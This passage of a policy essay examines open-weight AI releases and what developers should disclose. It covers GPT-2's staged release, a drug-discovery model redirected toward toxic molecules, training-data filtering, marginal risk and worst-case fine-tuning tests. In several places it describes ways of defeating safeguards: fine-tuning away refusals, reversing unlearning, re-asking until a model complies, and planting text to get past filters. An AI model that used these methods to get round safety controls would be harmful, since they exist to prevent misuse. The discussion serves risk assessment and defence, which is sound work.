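Many defenders can do without a corrected model. Security teams can repair their own networks, and social media companies can look for signs of automated posting, such as many accounts sharing one internet address, whichever model wrote the posts. The triage firm will install a corrected version because it wants a tool that works. Public weights only slightly reduce what these defenders gain from disclosure.

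People with no such measures available gain much less. A woman whose likeness someone has trained into an image model cannot protect herself by reading how the training works, while a forum user who wants to make more such images can use every detail. The second premise is close to correct for this kind of information, so the case for publishing the information to everyone is weak.

### GPT-2: nine months of withholding

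OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known attempt to put the argument into practice. The model wrote coherent paragraphs, which was unusual in February 2019. OpenAI had trained four versions but at first released only the smallest, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or produce abusive posts automatically. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

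OpenAI also withheld the training data, so the case concerns both release and disclosure, although most of the dispute was about the weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of withholding as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI and its partners used the delay for research. In a study at Cornell University, people rated hand-picked news stories by the 355-million-weight version as credible about 66% of the time. Stories by the two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the difference between the two largest versions was smaller than the difference between the 355-million and 774-million ones. Before OpenAI released the full model, it therefore had some evidence that this release would add less danger than the previous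 one.

Researchers at another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up each ideology. The fine-tuned versions were also harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but this is less protection than it appears to be. Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about one flag in six will be correct. OpenAI published the detector's code to help other researchers, and acknowledged that attackers could use it to make their text harder to catch.

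**Would attackers have got the model anyway?** Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version before OpenAI had released the full model, partly to show that anyone determined could do the same. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to researchers. OpenAI itself came to accept that "security through obscurity" would not work once it had described the model and released the smaller version. (Cryptographers have long made a similar point with Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.)

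Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. A government might employ people who could rebuild GPT-2, but most fraudsters do not. Solaiman and colleagues found that the people discussing misuse on public forums showed little technical understanding, and they could not have done what the students did.

The reply is right about discovery, but sharing matters more than it implies. A fraudster does not have to rebuild a model if a student has posted one. OpenAI's withholding could therefore work only as long as everyone else with the necessary skill also held back. The Munich student did, but the Brown students posted their model. Withholding information about today's open-weight models has the same weakness, because thousands of people can study the weights and any of them can publish what they find.

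OpenAI managed to withhold the full model until it chose to release it. Stability AI was less successful with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. It first let people use the model only on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. A short written method is easier to pass on than a large file, so a developer that shares such a method with many partners should expect it to leak eventually.

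Withholding a model can also attract the interest of people who want to misuse it. OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and saw discussion of how to misuse GPT-2, though this discussion had declined by mid-May. It attributed the discussion to press coverage of its announcement, and most of that coverage was about the decision to withhold a dangerous model.

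Nobody can say how much harm OpenAI prevented by withholding the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months. OpenAI found no direct misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, even of the smaller versions that people could already download. If nobody was misusing those, attackers probably lacked interest or skill, and withholding the largest version prevented little. But Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring could not rule out use by governments or organised criminals.

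Critics at the time argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use for propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that later models soon began to overcome this weakness, for instance by letting the user supply a headline. They advise judging a publication by the line of research it opens up as well as by the first model.

### A break-even calculation

The disagreement can be put in numbers. The following calculation is an illustration, and none of its figures is a measurement.

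Suppose that a model causes 100 units of harm a year if its developer discloses nothing. Disclosing one item of information helps attackers and raises the harm by a fraction *a*. It also lets defenders prevent a fraction *d* of the harm that would then occur. The result is

100 × (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*).

Disclosure reduces harm if (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) is below 1, which is the same as requiring

*d* > *a* / (1 + *a*).

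If *a* is 10%, harm falls only if *d* is above about 9%. With *d* at 15%, harm falls from 100 to 93.5, but with *d* at 5% it rises to 104.5.

Public weights can reverse the answer for the same piece of information. Suppose the first result, 93.5, is for a closed model. If the weights were public, attackers might use the information more, raising *a* to 20%, and defenders might use it less, lowering *d* to 10%. Harm would then rise to 108. When the first two premises are true, this is their effect.

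The other two premises change the baseline for this result. So far the calculation has assumed that silence keeps harm at 100. If attackers have a chance *p* of getting the information anyway, through a leak or their own work, silence leaves an expected harm of 100 × (1 + *pa*). With *a* at 10% and *p* at one half, that is 105, slightly worse than the 104.5 from disclosing with *d* at only 5%. As *p* approaches 1, any benefit to defenders is enough to justify disclosure.

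The effect of public weights differs between items. The table gives a judgement of the direction, since nobody has measured *a* or *d*.

| Item | What public weights do to *a* | What they do to *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, computation and training code | Lower it, because nobody has to rebuild a model they can download | Little |
| Data-filtering rules | Raise it, because a holder of the weights can try to train the missing material back in | Little |
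| Wordings that get past refusals | Lower it for people able to strip out the refusals, but make the wordings useful for longer to everyone else | Lower it, because old copies stay vulnerable |
| Records of how the developer fine-tuned the model for harm | Raise it a great deal, because a holder can repeat the training | Little, and *d* is small to begin with |
| A summary of what the model can do for an attacker | Raise it slightly, by showing which model to choose | Little, because defenders repair their own systems |
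| Faults that affect ordinary users, such as poor advice in one language | Almost nothing | Lower it slightly, because each user has to install the correction |

On these judgements, the argument for withholding is strong for records of harmful fine-tuning, fairly strong for detailed filtering rules, and weak for summaries of test results and for ordinary faults, even though all four could appear in the same safety report.

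The formula leaves out timing. Attackers can use a published method the same day, while a defence may take months to build, so *a* can reach its full size before *d* rises above zero. The formula also treats all harm as one quantity. A developer might reasonably refuse a disclosure that slightly raises the chance of a mass killing, even if it would also prevent a great deal of fraud.

### The drug-discovery experiment

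In a 2022 commentary, Fabio Urbina and three co-authors put these questions to chemists. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to explain how somebody might misuse its technology. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the researchers had their own commercial model, which normally avoids toxic molecules, look for them instead.

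In under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than one of the deadliest nerve agents. The researchers did not narrow the list further, and they did not make or test any of the substances. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions were bound to be wrong. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says the experiment showed how easily a drug-design model can be redirected, not that the proposed molecules were toxic.

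The researchers published the idea, the time it took and the general result, but withheld the details needed to repeat the work. Ekins, the company's chief executive, recounts in his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute behind the conference, approved the commentary before submission. The researchers had already censored themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more.

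The part they published served as a warning. The authors briefed the White House science office, and Ekins lists later invitations from chemical weapons bodies, a defence agency and scientific societies, and a phone call from the FBI. Urbina said he and his colleagues had found no guidance on misuse for people applying machine learning to chemistry. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this case, in which publication helps defenders because they had not noticed the danger. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, was surprised mainly by how shocked the field was. He told Chemistry World that reversing the model's objective should have been a natural test for any such company.

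Chris von Csefalvay (2022), a critic of the commentary, argues in *A different shade of grey* that almost anybody who designs drugs by computer already knew the tools could be used to design toxic molecules. He also thinks the danger is small, because predicted toxicity is only one of many properties a weapon needs, no model can reliably show whether a substance is practical to make, and existing chemical weapons are lethal enough.

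Other commentators shared part of this view. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac doubted that more toxic compounds would make a qualitative difference. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* adds that the obstacles between a design and a product, including raw materials, manufacturing and oversight, are also why AI has not yet produced miracle drugs.

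If these critics are right, *a* was tiny, because specialists already had the idea and people without laboratories could not apply it. But the practical obstacles may not last. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, argues that AI tools are making chemical weapons slightly but significantly easier to produce. An expert group convened by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, similarly concludes in *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026) that AI models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to identify dangerous chemicals. Such tools would bring more people into the Goldilocks zone, and details that were nearly useless to amateurs in 2022 could become useful to them later. Since a publication is permanent, this is a good reason to have left those details out.

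Von Csefalvay also criticises the commentary's proposed remedies, which were to restrict access to such models, create a hotline for reporting misuse and teach more ethics. He argues that a government or a well-funded group could get round any of these, while the publicity might bring rules that hinder ordinary research. His point about governments is hard to dispute, but it does not settle the matter for less capable people, whom withholding is most likely to stop.

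Defenders needed little of what the authors withheld. Raising the alarm required only the idea and the result. The OPCW group proposes that the organisation use similar tools to identify threats missing from the treaty's lists, and to prepare detection and protective equipment before anyone uses a new agent. Its staff and partner laboratories can build such tools without the commentary's unpublished details. The authors therefore gave up very little *d* to keep *a* down, which is the best case for withholding part of a finding. Ekins was still not sure they had withheld enough, and asked in his slides whether they should have published at all.

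Collaborations Pharmaceuticals owned the model used in the experiment and could decide who had access to it. The authors said they would restrict their future models or offer them only through an API. A company that had already released the model's weights could not have restricted access to it, and could only have chosen how much to publish about redirecting it.

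## Whether safeguards should depend on secrecy

A developer that has released a model's weights can still keep secret how the model's safeguards work, and may hope that this makes them harder to defeat. Designers of ciphers and computer systems have debated for more than a century whether such secrecy improves security, and most now think it is a poor thing to rely on.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

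In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs' principle, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." The principle still allows a cipher to rely on a key, a short secret that users can change more easily than the whole design if someone steals it.

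*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains why security researchers came to agree with Kerckhoffs. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so hiding the design leaves the flaw for someone else to find. Designers who rely on secrecy may also feel safer than they are. If outsiders can study a system, they can report its faults, and other designers learn what to avoid.

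Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help a system that is already well defended, because attackers must first find out how it works. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. One test is whether the system would still be fairly safe if its design leaked. A bank with a thick vault door would be, even if its guard rota got out, but savings hidden under a floorboard would not. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish every detail, so the bank can keep its rota secret.

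### Does the principle fit a model that anyone can alter?

Unlike a cipher, an open-weight model has no secret key. Everything that makes it refuse a request is in the file, so an attacker holds the entire mechanism and can change it. Copy protection on films and games is a closer comparison, because the customer owns the machine that is supposed to enforce the restrictions. Hall and colleagues mention copy protection as a field where obscurity is still common.

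One could argue from this that Kerckhoffs's principle does not apply to open weights. Kerckhoffs assumed that a sound design was possible, and cryptographers have ciphers that stay secure when everyone knows how they work. Nobody has an equivalent for open weights. Hossain and colleagues overcame the refusals of every model they tested. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, add that an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make a skill impossible to recover. Safeguards can only make an attack harder. Secrecy does this too, so the argument would favor using both.

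A developer can use secrecy alongside other protections, but it shouldn't count on secrecy when deciding whether a release is safe. Attackers who have the weights can experiment in private, so the developer has no good way of knowing whether secrecy will delay them by a month or an afternoon.

Openness also helps less here than in ordinary software. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who warned that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they report. A fix to an open-weight model does not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

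The useful part of the principle is therefore its test of how a safeguard performs against somebody who knows all about it. Refusals perform badly, and so does unlearning, the attempt to delete a skill from a finished model. Retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, according to *International AI Safety Report*, an update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tried several unlearning methods on models with at most 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as geography facts and Perl programming. None of the methods removed the skill, withstood attack and left neighbouring skills intact all at once. Filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the skill, has done better.

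### How filtering works and why ignorance lasts

Refusal training happens after a model has learned most of what it knows. It changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge largely in place, so an attacker only has to change the responses back. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find it, prepare it and train the model on it.

The hard part is sorting hundreds of millions of documents without throwing out ordinary science. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages:

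1. A computer checks each document against a list of words, such as "pathogen", that are common in writing about dangerous biology. An AI model had drawn up the list from 24,453 documents on such subjects. If a document contains fewer than two of the listed terms, it stays in the training data with no further check.
2. A small language model reads the documents that the word list has flagged and estimates how likely each one is to be dangerous. The filter removes those above a set threshold. The researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples.

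The word list cleared more than 90% of documents with little computation, and running the classifier on the rest took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the main part of training, they preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list had flagged, 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they tried filtering both with and without the classifier. The word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%. The classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless, so a firm like the one building the triage tool has good reason to ask what a developer filtered out.

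O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which a model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

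They next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this throughout, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. A hospital that adapts a filtered model in good faith is therefore unlikely to restore what the filter kept out.

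The text for this attack came from the same collection as the word list, so the simulated attacker in effect knew exactly what the filter targeted. The filter still withstood the attack, under conditions close to those Kerckhoffs set.

The protection still has limits. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can afford this can probably afford more. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP material and tests cost over $200,000, and really dangerous text would be harder to write. The models were also small and less capable than others of their size, so the result may not hold for a model with a trillion weights.

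Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would then add little, because a person could use the same search engine without it. This is fair for a single fact, but less so for a novice who needs help understanding and combining a dozen papers. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied passages, though no combination of defences withstood every attack.

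Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. It seems best suited to removing precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Models whose training data was filtered to remove offensive language have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, perhaps because rudeness requires no special knowledge and a model may need to recognise abuse to avoid it. Casper and colleagues add that filtering works better on whole fields of science than on narrow topics within them, and leave open whether it can separate skill in attacking computers from skill in defending them.

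### The weaker result for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with less apparent effect. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI then trained gpt-oss and its closed model o4-mini not to refuse requests, and compared them. o4-mini performs about as well on general tests, but its biology data had not been halved. If the cuts had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but its scores were about what its general ability would predict.

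This is the failure that Casper and colleagues cite. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the data, since that is the difference OpenAI names between the two models' data, so it conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to. Suppose that 50 documents explain a laboratory technique. Halving the data leaves about 25 of them, which may be plenty for a large model, while a filter that catches 98% of such documents leaves one. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that reducing the material on a subject achieves little, but weaker evidence about removing it.

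More hopefully, OpenAI also concluded that if having half as much biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. That may be true, but it is reassuring only if the model did not already contain too much biology knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking material

The most prominent recent case concerns hacking. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test:

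| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced the improvement to security texts in the general data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The test for this skill asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and allows three attempts at each.

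The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The uncut version scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the released version scored 47.7 points higher. Maier thinks the effect is more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. This seems right, because a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still good at hacking.

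One reason may be that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned. Another is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for it. Dangerous virology is easier to separate from the skills customers pay for.

An outsider who wanted to judge Moonshot's claim would need to know several things.

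The four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21, though the test could also have had a multiple of 21 tasks. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that luck could easily produce. The jump from Kimi K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to put down to luck.

Anyone can now test the model Moonshot released, but the company has kept the version without the cuts, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of the cuts. Moonshot could let a trusted tester run both versions to find out what the uncut one can do, much as Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners.

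Moonshot's scores are for the model as released. For open weights, the amount of further training needed to restore the missing 9.5 points matters more. If a small amount is enough, the cuts are little better as a safeguard than a refusal.

Without knowing how much material Moonshot removed and how it chose that material, another developer can't tell whether to copy the method or try something stricter.

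Government tests help to assess another part of Moonshot's claim, that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a joint British and American assessment in July gave its predecessor, Kimi K3, an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The new model has caught up a good deal. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matches a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. This is consistent with Moonshot's claim, but does not show whether the cuts made any difference.

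### What publishing a filter would give away

Most developers that filter their data disclose even less than Moonshot did. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering for harmful content, but none explains precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues say that missing figures on the amount of data removed make results hard to compare, and that documentation often omits the computing power spent on filtering too. Nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to tell whether *Deep Ignorance* and gpt-oss differ because of the halving, because OpenAI's filter missed too much, or because a larger model learns more from what is left.

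"The filter" covers several items that carry different risks. The table gives a judgement about each one for a model whose weights are already public.

| Item | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects filtered and share of data removed | They can compare models and see which knowledge may be missing | Little, since they can test the model for gaps |
| The method in outline | Other developers can copy it, and critics can look for blind spots, such as languages it does not cover | Little against this model |
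| The word list | They can spot ordinary medical words that would remove harmless text | A guide to what the developer considers dangerous, and to wording that would get planted text into a later model |
| Overall error rates | They can judge how much dangerous text stayed in and how much harmless text went | A hint about whether the model is worth the effort |
| Error rates for each dangerous topic | Specialist testers know where to look | A map of where the knowledge probably survived |
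| The removed documents | Researchers can check the filter's mistakes directly | Ready-made material for retraining |

Reporting that a filter removed 8% of a developer's data does not show that the filter works, because removing 8% at random would leave 92% of the dangerous text. Readers need the filter's error rates, which are the share of dangerous documents it missed and the share of harmless ones it removed. Publishing these rates would not reveal to an attacker which documents got through.

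Whether to publish a word list is harder to decide. If an AI model compiled the list from published papers, as in *Deep Ignorance*, a competent attacker could guess most of it. A list written by biosecurity experts might include a concern that few people have thought of, and publishing that entry would do more harm than publishing the rest would do good. The developer could publish the list without such entries and say that it had left some out. If the developer is worried about planted text, it can wait to publish the list until it has stopped using it.

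*Deep Ignorance* shows that this division can work. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models so that others could attack and improve the method, but withheld the documents the filter had removed because they expect suitable text to be what attackers most lack. The filter's strength did not depend on keeping those documents secret, since the models had already resisted an attacker who had suitable text.

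A developer may have commercial reasons for publishing none of this, but security is a weak excuse for withholding the first two rows of the table and the overall error rates. A safeguard that would fail as soon as people learned how much data the developer had removed offered little protection in the first place.

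## Marginal risk and worst-case testing

Filtering and other safeguards can slow an attacker who has the weights but cannot stop a determined one. Developers who release weights therefore often argue that the release adds little to the harm people could already do. Outsiders can check this argument only with information that developers tend not to disclose.

### What marginal risk measures

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two amounts of expected harm:

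*M* = *H*₁ − *H*₀,

where *H*₁ is the harm to expect if the developer releases the model, and *H*₀ is the harm to expect if it does not and everything else stays the same. Total risk is *H*₁ alone. Capability is what the model can do in tests, which is not an amount of harm at all.

Suppose fraudsters cause 1,000 units of harm a year with the tools they have, and a new open-weight model would raise this to 1,010. The total risk is 1,010 and the marginal risk is 10. The model may write flawless scam letters, but it adds little harm if a dozen other models can write them too. An image model of modest general ability could add much more harm if it were the first that people could train on a stranger's face at home.

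Marginal risk can also be negative if defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. Bengio and colleagues reported that by January 2025 there was broad agreement that people should judge open release by the harm it adds or removes relative to closed models and other technologies. The same definition applies to disclosing information, where the sign of *M* depends on whether the break-even condition *d* > *a*/(1 + *a*) holds.

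### Six steps for estimating it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. They based them on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. For personalised scam emails, the steps would go like this:

1. Identify the threat. Who would send the emails, with what skill and money, and what would they use the model for?
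2. Establish the existing risk. How much damage do such emails do without open-weight models?
3. Describe the existing defences. How many of the emails do spam filters already catch?
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Do emails written with an open-weight model get past the filters more often?
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Could better filters, perhaps built on the same models, catch the new emails?
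6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One might be that scammers are short of good text rather than of ways to deliver it.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to one study for each of seven kinds of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps.

| Misuse | Study | Main gap they found |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Hazell, 2023 | No analysis of whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems |
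| Cyberattacks | Seger and colleagues, 2023 | No evidence that open-weight models had contributed to attacks, and no comparison with closed models or web search |
| Disinformation | Musser, 2023 | Measured the cost of writing posts, but not the probably larger cost of spreading them |
| Biological weapons | Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | No comparison with what people can find on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019 | Little direct comparison with closed models or other tools |
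| Sexual images of adults without consent | Lakatos, 2023 | No comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Thiel and colleagues, 2023 | None |

The gaps do not show that the risks were small. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may be sound and still leave the marginal risk unknown. Several of them worked for organisations that make or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though most were at universities and other research bodies.

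Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two threats, with opposite results. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. Photoshop takes skill, but once somebody has fine-tuned an image model on a particular woman, people with no skill can use it on a laptop. A closed service can at least enforce restrictions on such images. Defenders cannot recall the image models, so they recommended acting against the adapted versions and the sites that spread the pictures.

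They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated detection of software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same models on their own code first, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open-weight models. Closed models offered little extra protection, since a request to find flaws in code may come from the code's owner. In their example, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 spotted the same flaw.

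That judgement depended on the stated assumption that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. This assumption now needs re-examination. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. This does not refute the 2024 finding, because writing an attack from a published fix is a different task from finding an unknown flaw, but it makes the finding much less reassuring.

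### American policy since 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of widely available model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The report assessed open-weight models by their marginal risk and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them. It advised the government instead to monitor them by collecting and evaluating evidence, and to act if the risks grew.

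President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Guardrails Under Test* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary scheme. A few days after that deadline, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration's new guidelines for frontier model safety reviews exempted open-weight models made by American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the review framework.

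The exemption fits badly with the NTIA's advice, because monitoring was supposed to be the alternative to restriction. The government still tests some open-weight models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, which it assessed with Britain. But in September, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what the government should do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

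One argument for the exemption is that testing an open-weight model is pointless because criminals will use a version without its safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. A more direct reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model.

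### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did worst-case testing before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the version they published. These counts may be most misleading for the largest models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, in which the difference in dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards grew with model size.

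OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss but could train gpt-oss much further. Its researchers took the attacker's role, using the company's own best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it in biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but left this out of the exercise because it thought gpt-oss was nowhere near dangerous in that respect.

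The study compared the results with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability and with what people could get from existing models. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The existing models used for comparison in biology were the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. In hacking, the only existing model used for comparison was the ordinary o3.

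| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Specialist questions and practice in searching the web | 264 puzzles from hacking competitions |
| Effect of the training | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four main tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
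| Compared with open-weight models | The best overall, often by little | Not tested |
| Clearest weakness | Below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the adapted gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

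The hacking result shows why worst-case training sometimes changes little. Most of the gains in biology came from ending refusals and improving web search. In hacking, the original model never refused the tests, and web search produced something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly because of general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits, misusing its tools or giving up on a good approach too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker working on a private copy of the code might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed in a live network could not.

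In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI said its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the testing and concluded that the adapted model did not reach High capability in either domain. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It said these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's study probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open-weight models, because it did not give them the same harmful training. But it may have understated what gpt-oss could do, because the training sets were small, the software for running the model was simple, and OpenAI did not try to teach the model the biology documents it had filtered out. A test of this kind shows only what one team managed in the time it had, and a better team might manage more.

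One biology result also fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the marginal risk as minimal. On a test of troubleshooting failed experiments, both the original and the adapted gpt-oss did significantly better than the rival open-weight models. OpenAI built the test from laboratory procedures that are not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. A lead on one test is weak evidence of added harm, but a lead on this test is harder to dismiss than a lead on any of the others.

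### What has happened since

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 and proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

Open-weight models have meanwhile become much better at hacking. Without hints, the adapted gpt-oss had failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 got as far as the closed Claude Opus 4.5 on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The networks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the general clumsiness that protected the public in 2025 was fading. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers, who simply asked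 again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task.

AISI also found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A new model that is no more capable than an existing one could therefore still add risk if it is cheaper, because attackers could afford to run it far more often. OpenAI compared only test scores in its study and acknowledged that other factors, such as how easy a model is to run, might matter.

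### Ten small steps

Marginal risk is easiest to criticise for what it leaves out when releases follow one another. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 10% to existing harm, and that ten releases in a row each add 5%. Every one of them passes. The total after ten is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

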